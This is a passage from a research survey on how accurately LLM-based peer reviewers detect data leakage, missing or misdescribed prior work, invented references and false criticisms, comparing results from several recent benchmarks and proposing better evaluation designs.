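Programs can check for some leaks in code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a static analysis, which traces how data move through a program without running it. It looks for test data that enter training, preprocessing that uses both training and test data, and repeated use of the same test data to make choices. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) reports that the analysis was 92.9% accurate and found leakage in about 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks.

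Alturayeif and Hassine tried language models instead. They labelled 1,904 short pieces of Python code, 115 of which contained leakage. After training on the labelled examples, CodeBERT, a small model for programming languages, found 64% of the leaky test pieces, and 83% of the pieces it flagged contained leakage. A version that chose which examples to train on did slightly better overall and outperformed a GPT model that was given only a prompt. These were isolated pieces of code, but a reviewer would have to follow the data through a whole project.

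LLMs have difficulty checking whole projects. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked where the two disagreed. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of 92 real mismatches. Models had particular trouble when the paper omitted something the code did, which would include an undescribed preprocessing step. The test did not target leakage, though, and it excluded ordinary bugs. It would also exclude LeafSort, whose code matches its paper's description.

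More elaborate systems do better, but they can report too many mismatches between a paper and its code. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used several cooperating agents, which tended to over-interpret small differences. After the researchers added steps to filter out such reports, the system improved on earlier methods by up to 22.8% in recall and precision.

Code is not always enough either. LeafSort's code would show a random split, but not which photographs are of the same plant. *MalariaNet*, a paper on detecting malaria under the microscope, describes a public dataset of 27,558 cell images from about 200 patient slides. Researchers usually split it at random by cell, which puts cells from the same slide in both sets. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, so a system with the data could count the shared slides in seconds. A reviewer with only the paper would have to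 know how the dataset was made to suspect the overlap.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a remedy that takes less work, a 21-question form on which authors explain why their data do not leak. They report that it would have exposed every leak in the four civil-war papers. An LLM reviewer could check the answers against the paper, but nobody can verify them without the code and data.

### How to measure unprompted detection

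A better test would start with many papers whose leakage has been confirmed from the code or by rerunning the experiment, along with corrected versions of the same papers. The LLM would be asked for an ordinary review, with no mention of leakage. It would get credit only for identifying how the leakage occurred, such as photographs of the same plant appearing in both the training and test sets, because a vague warning about leakage would fit almost any paper. Researchers could repeat the test with a prompt like Varga's to measure how much that prompt helps, and again with the code and data.

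The corrections should be newer than the model's training data. The civil-war errors, for example, have been public since 2022, so a model might remember them.

Researchers could create more test cases by adding leaks to sound papers. If a paper describes assigning whole plants to either the training set or the test set, they could change that sentence to describe a random split of photographs. The change need not contradict anything else in the paper. But the reported accuracy would still come from the sound experiment, so the reviewer would have to find the leak from the procedure alone, without the suspiciously good results that helped Varga's models.

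Counting false alarms requires the corrected papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions contain leakage, and a reviewer flags 90 of them and 360 of the other 900. Only 20% of its 450 flags would be correct. This reviewer would probably still have given the correct answer on Varga's single paper.

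## Can they tell that relevant prior work is missing?

A missing reference usually leaves no clue in the manuscript, whereas leakage, a poor metric or an untuned baseline often does. An LLM reviewer therefore has to remember the earlier paper from its training or find it by search. The best models now do moderately well at the easier task of checking what authors say about the papers they cite, but there is much less evidence that they can name a paper the authors left out.

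In the LeafSort paper, problems with earlier work could take three forms:

| Fault | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed citation | The authors write that the leaf-colour method works only indoors, but its developers tested it in fields | The cited paper, which the reference list names |
| Relevant paper not cited | The authors do not mention the method that others published for the same task two years earlier | To recall or find a paper that the manuscript does not name |
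| Uncited paper that removes the claim to novelty | The earlier method also works in the same way as LeafSort | To find that paper and read it closely enough to compare the two methods |

LeafSort can still be new if the earlier method works differently, but the paper should cite that method and compare LeafSort with it. If the two methods work the same way, the paper contributes little that is new.

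### Cited papers that the authors misdescribe

The citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted were all misdescriptions. Some changed a number in a cited result or dropped one of its conditions, and others credited a well-known method to the wrong paper. The table gives the percentage of the roughly 45 errors in each field that each system found.

| Reviewer | Machine learning, one-sentence prompt | Machine learning, long prompt | Astrophysics, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt |
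|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.9 | 57.8 | 22.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.3 | 57.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Claude Code | 15.6 | 60.0 | 8.9 | 26.7 |
| Skepthical (built-in instructions) | – | 53.3 | – | 46.7 |

On the machine-learning papers, the best systems found 53% to 60% of the citation errors, while systems given the one-sentence prompt found 0% to 29%. Detailed prompts helped more with these errors than with other kinds. The 471-word list of error types raised GPT-5.5's detection rate to 42.2%, and the full instructions raised it to 57.8%. The capable systems found 51.9% of the blatant citation errors in machine learning and 21.5% of the subtle ones.

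The three models run in a single call had no tools, so they could check a claim about a cited paper only against what they had learned about that paper in training. With the long prompt, they found 47.4% of the errors in machine learning and 16.7% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in the models' familiarity with each field's literature. The manuscripts were newer than the models' training data, but many of the papers they cited were not.

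To test this explanation, the researchers had Claude sort the errors by whether a reader who knew the field could reject them without opening the cited paper. Such a reader could reject 14 of the errors in machine learning and 4 in astrophysics. If the mix had been the same in both fields, the models would still have found 39.6% of the machine-learning errors. About a quarter of the gap therefore came from easier errors, and the rest came from the models detecting the same kinds of errors more often in machine learning. Claude sorted the errors in a single pass, so the split is approximate.

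Skepthical downloads and reads cited papers, and its results differed little between the fields. Its main weakness was choosing what to check. In astrophysics its reviews caught 21 citation errors, but its citation module found only 11 of them. The module missed most of the others because it never selected those claims for checking. Searching for related work does not replace opening the cited source. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer searches arXiv for every paper, but it found only 8.9% of the citation errors in astrophysics.

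All these errors concern references already in the manuscript. A model that knows the literature well enough to notice a misattributed method might also notice that a famous paper is missing, but the audit did not test this.

### How a search for uncited work can fail

Finding an uncited paper takes several steps, and an error at any of them can keep the paper from reaching the later ones. OpenNovelty (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one of the most fully documented systems, checks whether earlier papers undermine a submission's novelty claims.

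The program first uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to condense the paper's main task into a phrase of 5 to 15 words and extract up to three claimed contributions. For LeafSort, a useful phrase would be "detecting disease in photographs of tomato leaves", because a phrase built around the name "LeafSort" would match nothing published earlier. The program works from extracted text, in which equations are often garbled, and does not analyse figures or tables. It may therefore miss a contribution expressed mainly as a formula or a diagram. Zhang and colleagues also warn that authors could deliberately use vague terms to weaken the search.

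The next step is to turn these statements into queries. OpenNovelty writes three queries for the task and three for each contribution, which makes 6 to 12 per paper. Each set of three has a main query and two paraphrases, because different fields use different names for the same thing. For example, an agricultural journal might call LeafSort's task "foliar pathology classification". Other systems search less widely. LimitGen's retrieval program writes a single query from the abstract when the search service does not already have the paper.

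The search returns far more papers than a model can read. For one paper on training LLM agents, OpenNovelty's queries returned 2,328 results, which the search engine's relevance check reduced to 546. OpenNovelty then removed duplicates and kept the 50 highest-ranked papers for the main task and 10 for each of three contributions, 73 different papers in all. A decisive paper that ranked eleventh for a contribution would be dropped unless it was also among the 50. The search engine's index also has gaps, including in its coverage of non-English papers, very recent preprints and specialist repositories.

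Two measurements suggest that systems are weakest at noticing missing prior work. PRISM, by Phan and colleagues, checks novelty claims in reviews against papers found through Semantic Scholar. In an audit, researchers found that the search had recovered only 34% of the works reviewers cited, and the researchers judged the evidence sufficient for only 17% of the claims.

The other measurement comes from Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. Their system gathers the papers a submission cites, adds the results of five keyword searches and ranks them all together. On 100 ICLR submissions, the papers it selected overlapped by only 32% with those it would have selected from the keyword searches alone. The system therefore depends heavily on a submission's own references to find relevant papers, and those references cannot lead it directly to a paper the submission doesn't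 cite.

A fair reviewer must also ignore work that appeared too late. OpenNovelty and the system by Afzal and colleagues both discard papers published after the submission. PRISM applies its cut-off by year, so it can admit papers published months after the deadline. A search can also find the submission itself, posted earlier as a preprint. This happened for 56% to 70% of the reviews in PRISM and inflated every system's novelty score. None of the three systems, as described, applies ICLR's rule, which also excuses authors from comparing with very recent publications and papers that exist only as preprints.

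The systems also differ in how much of each candidate paper they read. OpenNovelty compares the full text of the submission with the full text of one candidate at a time. The system by Afzal and colleagues reads the title, abstract and introduction of 20 papers, and PRISM's judge model reads only titles and abstracts. Suppose the abstract of LeafSort's predecessor is about crop monitoring in general, and the paper describes its tomato experiments only in section 5. Only the full-text comparison could reveal the overlap, and only if the earlier steps had kept the paper.

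Before complaining about a missing reference, a reviewer should check that the paper doesn't already cite it. OpenNovelty removes the reference lists before it compares papers, and its published procedure has no step for checking whether a submission already cites the papers it is compared with, so a person would have to do this. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for LLM reviewers, reports that removing the list helped models detect false statements about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, perhaps because the input was shorter. But a reviewer without the list sees only the citations in the text, and is more likely to demand a paper that the authors already cite.

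### Deciding whether an omission matters

OpenNovelty compares each claimed contribution with earlier papers and judges whether each paper can refute the claim, cannot refute it, or has an unclear relationship to it. To conclude that a paper can refute the claim, the model must quote matching passages from both papers. A program then searches the texts for the quotations and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it cannot find them. Zhang and colleagues accept that this will miss some real overlaps because they consider a false accusation more harmful to authors.

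The same caution makes the system less useful for finding papers that authors should have cited. In one published example, the submission presents a general framework for training agents in several environments, and an earlier paper trains agents in just one. OpenNovelty's verdict is "cannot refute", which is a reasonable judgment on novelty, but a human reviewer might still want the authors to cite the earlier paper and compare the two methods. OpenNovelty gives all partial overlaps of this kind the same verdict, with a note explaining the relationship.

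Whether authors needed to cite a paper is partly a matter of taste. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which tests how well AI systems write related-work sections, uses an LLM to separate essential references from optional ones. Many sections written by people contained a large number of optional references, which depend on how the authors choose to tell their story. A reviewer who treated every related paper as a required citation would therefore make many requests that authors could reasonably refuse. ICML instructs reviewers to ask whether the omitted work would change the conclusions, which is a better test, but a model can apply it only after reading the omitted paper.

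### Tests that remove literature

LimitGen comes closest to testing whether LLMs notice missing prior work. Xu and colleagues altered the literature review of 250 papers in one of three ways. One edit deleted the discussion of a whole topic. For example, a paper on combining state-space models with mixtures of experts lost its account of earlier work on mixtures of experts. Another edit added about 50 words on an irrelevant topic, and the third introduced a factual error about an existing method. The table gives the share of papers in which GPT-4o raised the right kind of weakness.

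| Edit | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Topic deleted | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Irrelevant passage added | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False statement about an existing method | 56.2% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o's perfect score for deleted topics is weak evidence that it noticed which topics were missing. The prompt directed it to the literature review, and any complaint that the review was too narrow earned credit. That complaint is an obvious one to make about any paper, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini also scored 100%. GPT-4o's critiques averaged only 2.69 out of 5 for closeness to the planted weakness, where 3 means related but not identical.

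The score of zero for detecting irrelevant passages fits this explanation. A paragraph on image generators in a paper about language models should be easy to notice, but a model that habitually recommends adding literature is unlikely to flag a passage as irrelevant.

In the altered papers, retrieval could not improve the literature-review score, which was already 100%. Its gain for false statements may be only two papers, because the rates fit a sample of 16. On the real ICLR submissions, Xu and colleagues found that models did worst on the literature review and that retrieval helped most there. Retrieval can supply the name of an overlooked method, which a model without search may not know.

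The choice of retrieved papers mattered, though only slightly on one of two measures. LimitGen's program gathers up to 20 candidates, and GPT-4o-mini ranks them by their abstracts and keeps the top five. In a test on 100 submissions, Xu and colleagues compared giving GPT-4o-mini these five papers with giving it the five lowest-ranked ones. Its overlap with the human reviewers' points rose from 15.0% to 16.4% with the best five and to 15.8% with the worst five. The difference was clearer in human raters' scores for how specific and practical the critiques were, which rose by 0.77 points out of 5 with the best papers and by 0.09 with the worst.

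Even a reliable result on deleted topics would be weak evidence about whether LLM reviewers can notice a single missing reference. The paper on mixtures of experts still named the technique in its title, so a reader could tell that the literature review had skipped it. If the review had covered mixtures of experts and omitted only the most important paper, a reader could not have told from the text that anything was missing.

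No published study appears to have deleted one key reference from a paper and checked whether an LLM reviewer asks for it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) offers indirect evidence. It gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, then asked what was missing. Models from mid-2025 had trouble even though they could compare the two versions directly. However, the documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and newer models may do better. Reviewing a paper is also a different task, because the reviewer has no complete version to compare it with but may know the field.

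Testing this by deleting a reference from a paper would require several precautions. Researchers would have to remove every mention of the chosen work, including any comparison with it in the results. They would need papers newer than the model's training data, because the model might have memorized the original reference list. If the model could search, they would have to block the original paper, including any preprint, because it would reveal the answer. They should count a review as correct only if it names the deleted work or describes it unmistakably. They would also need the model's review of the unaltered paper, to check that it did not request other references just as readily.

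Real omissions could also provide evidence. Zhang and colleagues plan a benchmark of papers whose reviewers disputed a novelty claim by citing specific earlier work, including cases in which the authors acknowledged overlooking it. This would avoid artificial edits, but it would include only omissions that human reviewers caught.

### Judging whether a paper is new

Studies of LLM novelty judgments usually measure agreement with human reviewers. Afzal and colleagues tested their system on 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty at length. The system retrieves related work, then uses GPT-4.1 to extract each paper's methods, problems and claims, describe how work in the field is related, and compare the submission's claimed advances with the closest earlier work. A judge model checked whether each assessment matched the reasons and conclusion of a human review. The other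 AI systems compared were OpenReviewer-8B, which cannot search, and DeepReviewer, a fine-tuned model that can.

| Assessment compared with a human review | Same reasoning | Same conclusion | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System by Afzal and colleagues | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
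| OpenReviewer-8B | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

The system agreed with human reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with one another. Afzal and colleagues suggest that this is because it considers several kinds of novelty for every paper, whereas one reviewer may concentrate on the method and another on the application. A longer assessment that covers both can partly match each reviewer.

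Other features of the test may have raised the score. The researchers studied the reviews of these 182 papers when they designed the prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, rewrote the human comments into a uniform style, and acted as the judge. The result was closer when three doctoral students compared assessments side by side. They preferred the system's assessment to the human one in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie.

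Most of the improvement came from adding detailed instructions to a simple prompt, which raised agreement with the human conclusion from 24.7% to 71.5% of cases. Together, extracting each paper's contents in a structured form and describing the field added less than five percentage points.

The table does not show whether the system found prior work that the authors had missed. Its instructions cover missing comparisons, but its score measured agreement with reviewers, who may have missed the same papers. When it disagreed with a reviewer, it was usually more favourable to the submission. Failing to find an important earlier paper would also make a system more favourable, but the study does not establish the cause.

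PRISM scores a review's claims about novelty instead of measuring agreement. Phan and colleagues extract each statement about novelty from a review and find related papers. A judge model then rates how well those papers support the statement, from -2 to +2, and PRISM converts the average rating to a score between 0 and 1. On 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, human reviews scored 0.802. The five LLM reviewers ranged from 0.769 for DeepReviewer to 0.854 for SEA, a model fine-tuned on reviews.

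SEA's lead does not show better judgment, because it called the contribution novel in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% for humans, and such claims are easy to support. A claim that a paper is new looks correct if the search finds no close predecessor, while a claim that it is not new gets full credit only if the search finds the specific paper that came first. Human and LLM reviews both scored lower on claims that a paper was not new. DeepReviewer, the only one of the five that searched the literature, was the most sceptical and had the lowest score.

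If LeafSort's predecessor were missing from PRISM's search results, a review that praised LeafSort as the first method of its kind would score well, and a review that correctly named the predecessor could score badly. This could happen often, because the search recovers about a third of the works that reviewers cite. The extraction step adds more noise, because only 42% of the statements it picked out were judgments about novelty. Removing the invalid statements changed the ranking and shifted scores by about 0.06, most of the gap between the highest and lowest systems.

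OpenNovelty has no accuracy figures yet. Zhang and colleagues ran it on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and published all the reports. They say it can find closely related papers that authors may overlook, but they call this analysis preliminary and have not yet compared the system with expert judgments.

### Invented and irrelevant references

LLM reviewers can also demand that authors cite papers that do not exist. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) tested how often this happens by generating 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with five models, none of which could search. A program picked out references in standard academic formats and looked them up in three bibliographic databases.

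Four of the models, including GPT-5, produced no references in these formats. OpenReviewer-8B produced 0.19 per review, and the databases confirmed 33% of them. Human reviews contained 0.11 per review, and the databases confirmed 35%. Human reviewers are unlikely to have invented two-thirds of the papers they cite, so most of their unconfirmed references probably reflect incomplete databases or bad formatting. The 33% for OpenReviewer-8B is therefore not a measure of how often it invents papers. The four models with no references may still have cited papers informally, for example by a surname and "et al.", which the program ignored and which gives an author too little information to check.

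Audits of research papers have run into the same difficulty. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* began as a preprint reporting that 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of LLM research (2026) matched nothing online. After a reader questioned the number, the researchers re-examined the data and withdrew the result. Errors in extracting text from the PDFs, such as broken identifiers and pieces of tables read as citations, had looked like invented references. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a more careful check, in which several LLM agents look for each reference and compare its title, authors, venue and year with outside records. The check is designed for manuscripts, but it would work on any review that gives full references.

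Web search greatly reduces the risk of citing works that don't exist. GPT-5 wrote the AAAI-26 reviews with web search, and the organisers found no invented citations in the sample they checked. Reviews written without search are riskier because the model has to reconstruct titles and authors from memory.

Confirming that a paper exists does not show that it is relevant, and Żurawicki and colleagues leave that question to future work. For example, a review might say that LeafSort repeats an existing study, when that study actually grades tomatoes by ripeness. The reference would pass every database check, and the authors would have to read the study to show that the criticism is wrong. OpenNovelty's paired quotations make this easier by showing the authors which passages supposedly overlap.

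## How often do they criticise a paper for something untrue?

The complaint that LeafSort has no ablation is a false claim of absence, and an area chair who has not read the appendix may believe it. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists false claims of absence as one of four kinds of factual error in reviews. The other three are misreading the paper, summarising it wrongly, and asserting something that has no basis in it.

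Their collection, ReviewFact, contains 9,267 comments from human and AI reviews of 217 papers, with labels based on expert judgments. In one comment, the reviewer objects that a method is hard to reproduce because its developers tested it only on Gopher, a language model that is not publicly available. But they had also tested it on a public model, OPT-6B, and put the results in Appendix A.4. Duan and Li (2026) give a similar example in *TADDLE*, where an LLM reviewer complains that a paper does not extend to classification with more than two classes, although a section of the appendix covers this.

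Some false claims of absence look like questions. "Did the authors test other models?" implies that they did not.

A claim that something is missing also takes more work to check than most criticisms. A reviewer can confirm a wrong total from the table alone, but to confirm that a paper has no ablation, they have to look through all of it and recognise an ablation that may go by another name, such as "Contribution of each colour channel".

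### Why reviewers miss what is there

Some false criticisms may come from length limits. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, for example, reads at most 15 pages, and a model that isn't warned about missing pages can easily assume that their contents are absent from the paper. A warning in the prompt may help. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 only the first ten pages of some NeurIPS papers, and told it that appendices might be missing and that it should not penalise the papers for this.

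Errors in converting a PDF to text are better documented. When Bianchi and colleagues examined false flags from their GPT-5 checker, they typically traced them to unusual notation or conversion errors. In one paper, the converter dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n became 1/n, and GPT-5 reported a mistake. In another, GPT-5 matched an "else" in an algorithm to the wrong "if", although the paper's indentation showed the correct match. In both cases GPT-5 wrongly reported an error, not an omission. But a converter that drops a root sign could also drop a column of a table, and the model could then report a baseline as missing because it was absent from the converted text.

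The file format also affects how many problems a model reports. In Zhang and Abernethy's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed an average of 1.6 problems per paper when it read PDFs and 3.4 when it read the LaTeX source.

LLM reviewers can lose track of what is in an appendix even when they have it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave three models access to the main text, supplementary files, figures and code of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Scientists in the relevant subfields then rated each criticism. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses, one of which was losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files.

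A model may also make a stock criticism without checking whether it applies. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 claims that human reviewers had disputed in rejected NeurIPS submissions, and asked for a weakness in each claim. The answers tended to be generic, and some said the paper did not discuss the claim at all, although the claim came from the paper and the prompt included both. In those cases the model had either missed the relevant text or failed to recognise it.

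None of these studies measured how many of the false claims that something is missing come from each cause. Researchers could test for stock criticism by comparing how often a model reports a missing ablation in papers that include one and in LimitGen's copies without it.

### Wrong flags from a GPT-5 checker

The clearest measurement of precision on machine-learning papers comes from a December 2025 study by Bianchi and colleagues, who ran their checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. One GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second call checked each one and removed any it considered false. The prompts told GPT-5 not to comment on novelty, writing quality or the choice of experiments.

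The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers divided 60 papers among themselves and checked whether each of the 316 reported mistakes was real. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, and rejected 53.

If the same share of flags is wrong across all 2,500 papers, the checker raises 0.78 wrong flags per paper (16.8% of 4.66), or nearly 2,000 in total.

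The 60 papers were not typical, because the researchers sampled only those with at least one flag that the checker had marked as potentially substantive, meaning it might affect the results or mislead a reader. On average, each paper had 5.3 flags, of which 0.9 were wrong. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive.

The checker can also correctly identify a mistake but propose a bad fix. It proposed fixes for 207 of the confirmed mistakes, and the researchers accepted 157. The other 50, about a quarter, were wrong or inadequate.

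These figures probably overstate how reliable LLM reviewers are in general, because the checker dealt only with mistakes that have a right answer, whereas conference reviewers also judge baselines, metrics and related work.

### False alarms on clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms in November 2026, using the original versions of the 15 machine-learning papers from their audit, without the planted errors. These versions can still contain mistakes, so a criticism of one isn't automatically false. GPT-4.1 first picked out the definite criticisms in each review, leaving out any that were tentative or open to interpretation. Models or programs then classified each of these as confirmed, doubtful or clearly false, and only the clearly false ones count towards the false-positive rate.

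The two small fine-tuned models had the highest rates of rejected flags. Of the other nine systems, six had rates below 10%. The remaining three were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each given the long instructions in a single call, with rates from 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical, which runs code and retrieves cited papers, had 4.0% of its 99 flags rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the one-sentence prompt had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but found only 11.1% of the planted errors.

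Across the nine systems, 67% of the flags about mathematics were false, compared with 3% of those about general issues. Mathematics flags made up half of all false positives.

This difference helps to explain an odd result for GPT-5.5. The long instructions reduced its false alarms but raised its false-positive rate:

| GPT-5.5 on 15 clean papers | One-sentence prompt | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
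| All flags | 131 | 69 |
| Clearly false flags | 12 | 9 |
| False-positive rate | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |

False flags fell by a quarter, but the total fell by almost half, so the false ones became a larger share. General-issue flags are rarely wrong, and most systems raised about half as many of them when given the long instructions. Suppose a reviewer raises 100 general flags and 5 about mathematics. At the average error rates, about 6% of the 105 would be false. If the reviewer drops 55 of the general flags and keeps the rest, about 9% of the remaining 50 would be false.

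With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 made fewer false accusations per paper and found more of the planted errors, which is better for an author. But each flag was slightly less likely to be correct, which is worse for an area chair deciding whether to believe it. With only 15 papers and about ten false flags for each prompt, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The 67% for mathematics is uncertain because Zubeldia and colleagues tested those flags with the mathematics module from Skepthical, their own reviewer, and no human checked the verdicts. The figure also conflicts with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who found that 54.0% of their flags concerned mathematics or formulas. If 67% of those had been false, at least 36% of all their flags would have been false, more than twice the share they found. Both results could still be right for their own systems, because Bianchi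 and colleagues' checker used a second call to remove bad flags, and the two studies may have counted different things as mathematics. Authors who used Google's tool at STOC and ICML also complained of false claims about their proofs, which suggests that the problem is real even if its size is unclear.

### Precision in wider reviews

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that 45 scientists had spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. The study covered criticisms of all kinds, including those about experimental design, but in the physical, biological and health sciences rather than machine learning. The scientists counted a criticism as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly.

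GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct 86.2% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 83.7% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's 81.9%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 92.3%. The AI reviews contained about four criticisms each, so about 0.6 to 0.8 per review were incorrect. The GPT-5 checker and GPT-5.5 in the audit raised similar numbers of wrong flags per paper, although the three studies used different papers and definitions.

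Some of the incorrect criticisms were matters of opinion. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed about the correctness of 14.2% of them, roughly as often as the models were wrong. Song and colleagues later used these ratings to separate factual errors from errors of judgment, and classed only 2.5% of the human and AI comments combined as factual errors.

The choice of judge can matter even more when the judge is a model. In Zhang and Abernethy's 2025 test on withdrawn papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags had an estimated precision of 70.7% when Gemini was the judge and 39.7% when o3 was. Older figures from model judges alone are therefore weak evidence of how often LLM reviewers are wrong. The human checks, which found that 14% to 18% of criticisms were wrong, are better evidence.

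### Kinds of false criticism

Three benchmarks go into more detail about the ways in which a criticism can be false or unsupported, though they define the problem differently.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) call a review statement a hallucination if the paper under review contradicts it or does not support it. They divide hallucinations into nine broad types, including wrong numbers, wrong names, false attributions, overgeneralisation, exaggeration and faulty reasoning, and then into much finer ones. "LeafSort labels 84.0% of the test photographs correctly" would be a wrong number if the paper gave a different figure. The definition excludes harsh tone, unfair judgments of novelty and ideas for future work.

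Under Duan and Li's categories, a review can be deficient without containing a false statement. Their first category, information error, covers reviewers who misread the paper, and "careless" covers those who overlook relevant evidence, as in the example about multi-class classification. The other categories are claims about the paper without justification, criticism without a usable suggestion, hostile language, and biased double standards.

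Ou and colleagues ask whether a criticism addresses something the paper claims. In 60 human reviews of 41 NeurIPS submissions, experts found 168 weaknesses related to claims and could link 120 of them to a specific claim. When the four models wrote their own criticisms of the disputed claims, GPT-4o judged that more than 80% raised a different issue from the human reviewer's, though these criticisms could still be true. The result is better evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote vague criticisms than that they wrote false ones.

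### How common are these errors in real reviews?

None of the three benchmarks measures how often ordinary LLM reviews contain errors. Lin and colleagues planted false statements in human reviews. Duan and Li told their models to review badly for 60 of the 90 reviews in their main test set, for example by misreading trends in figures. Experts judged only 28 of the 90 deficient. That 31% reflects how well the models followed the instructions more than how often an ordinary LLM review is bad.

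Two studies checked real conference reviews, which are mostly written by humans, for errors. Lin and colleagues had annotators examine 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews and found 20 genuine hallucinations, fewer than 2 per 100 reviews. *ReviewScore* (2025), a study of reviews at AI conferences, reports much higher rates, with annotators judging 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions to be misinformed.

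The two studies' definitions explain more of the gap than what each one counts. *ReviewScore* counts a question as misinformed if the paper already answers it, and a weakness as misinformed if any of its premises is wrong, even an unstated one. By that standard, a reviewer who asks for an ablation that is in the appendix has made a mistake, but annotators looking for invented facts might not count it. One study counts whole reviews and the other counts single points, but that cannot explain the gap, because a review with five weaknesses, each with a 15.2% chance of being misinformed, would contain at least one misinformed weakness about 56% of the time.

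ReviewFact, by Song and colleagues, found factual errors in 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers, a rate between the other two. Many of those comments are single sentences (the median length is 17 words), and many make no claim that could be false.

### Can a program catch false criticisms?

If a conference could detect false criticisms automatically, it could remove them before authors saw the reviews. Automatic detection works well on planted errors but much less well on naturally occurring ones.

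Four existing programs for checking whether a source supports a statement were about as accurate as guessing on whole reviews in HalluPeer (51% or 52%). GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the reviews with planted errors, but it also flagged so many unaltered ones that its accuracy was only 58%. On single sentences, its accuracy was 80%. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on their planted errors, it reached 90% accuracy on whole reviews and did almost as well on errors written by other models.

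On the 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, the fine-tuned detector caught all 20 hallucinations but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. That is about 250 false alarms, so only about one in 14 flagged reviews would contain a real hallucination. Some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper, and the detector could not tell whether the exaggeration came from the paper or the reviewer.

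Duan and Li's system, TADDLE, uses one model to plan the checks and four specialised prompts to carry them out. One prompt compares the review's statements with the paper, and the others classify errors, look for usable suggestions, and look for bias or hostility. A small fine-tuned model makes the final decision. TADDLE correctly classified 90.0% of the 90 test reviews, all written by DeepSeek V3.2, which corresponds to catching about 21 of the 28 deficient reviews and wrongly flagging about 2 of the other 62.

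Fact-checking accounted for only part of this success. Removing the prompt for bias and tone lowered the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.68, while removing the fact-checking prompt lowered it to 0.74. The system was much worse at identifying the type of fault, with an average F1 of 0.43 across the six categories. It reads appendices only as summaries of up to 500 tokens per subsection, so it could miss the same ablation that the reviewer missed.

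Song and colleagues tested checkers on errors from real reviews. They measured how often a checker rated a randomly chosen false comment lower than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5, which read the whole paper for every comment, scored 63.2% on language-processing reviews, 66.9% on machine learning and 67.8% on the natural sciences. With its reasoning turned off, its score on the language-processing reviews fell to 49.3%.

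Their own method, PremiseCheck, uses two models. GPT-5.5 first rewrites the comment as up to six plain statements without seeing the paper. The comment about Gopher, for example, depends on the statement that the developers tested no other model. Jev, a cheaper model that returns a probability instead of text, then checks each statement against the paper. The comment receives the lowest of these probabilities, because one false premise is enough to make it wrong. PremiseCheck's accuracy was 63.0%, 68.7% and 67.5%, about the same as GPT-5.5 alone, at about half the cost.

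So the best checkers can rank comments for a human to examine, but they are not accurate enough to delete any on their own. The errors in ReviewFact may be especially hard to catch, because most of them got past an expert reviewer. An LLM reviewer's mistakes might be easier to catch if they came from a bad PDF conversion and the checker had a better copy of the paper.

### What reduces false criticism?

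The simplest remedy is to have a model check its own criticisms. The AAAI-26 system did this with every review, and the GPT-5 checker used a second call for the same purpose. After that call, 16.8% of the flags in the human-checked sample were still wrong. Bianchi and colleagues do not report precision without the second call, so how much it helped is unknown. Such a check can also remove correct flags. The full checker found 60.0% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in five of their own papers, but they did not test whether the second call had discarded correct flags for any of the others.

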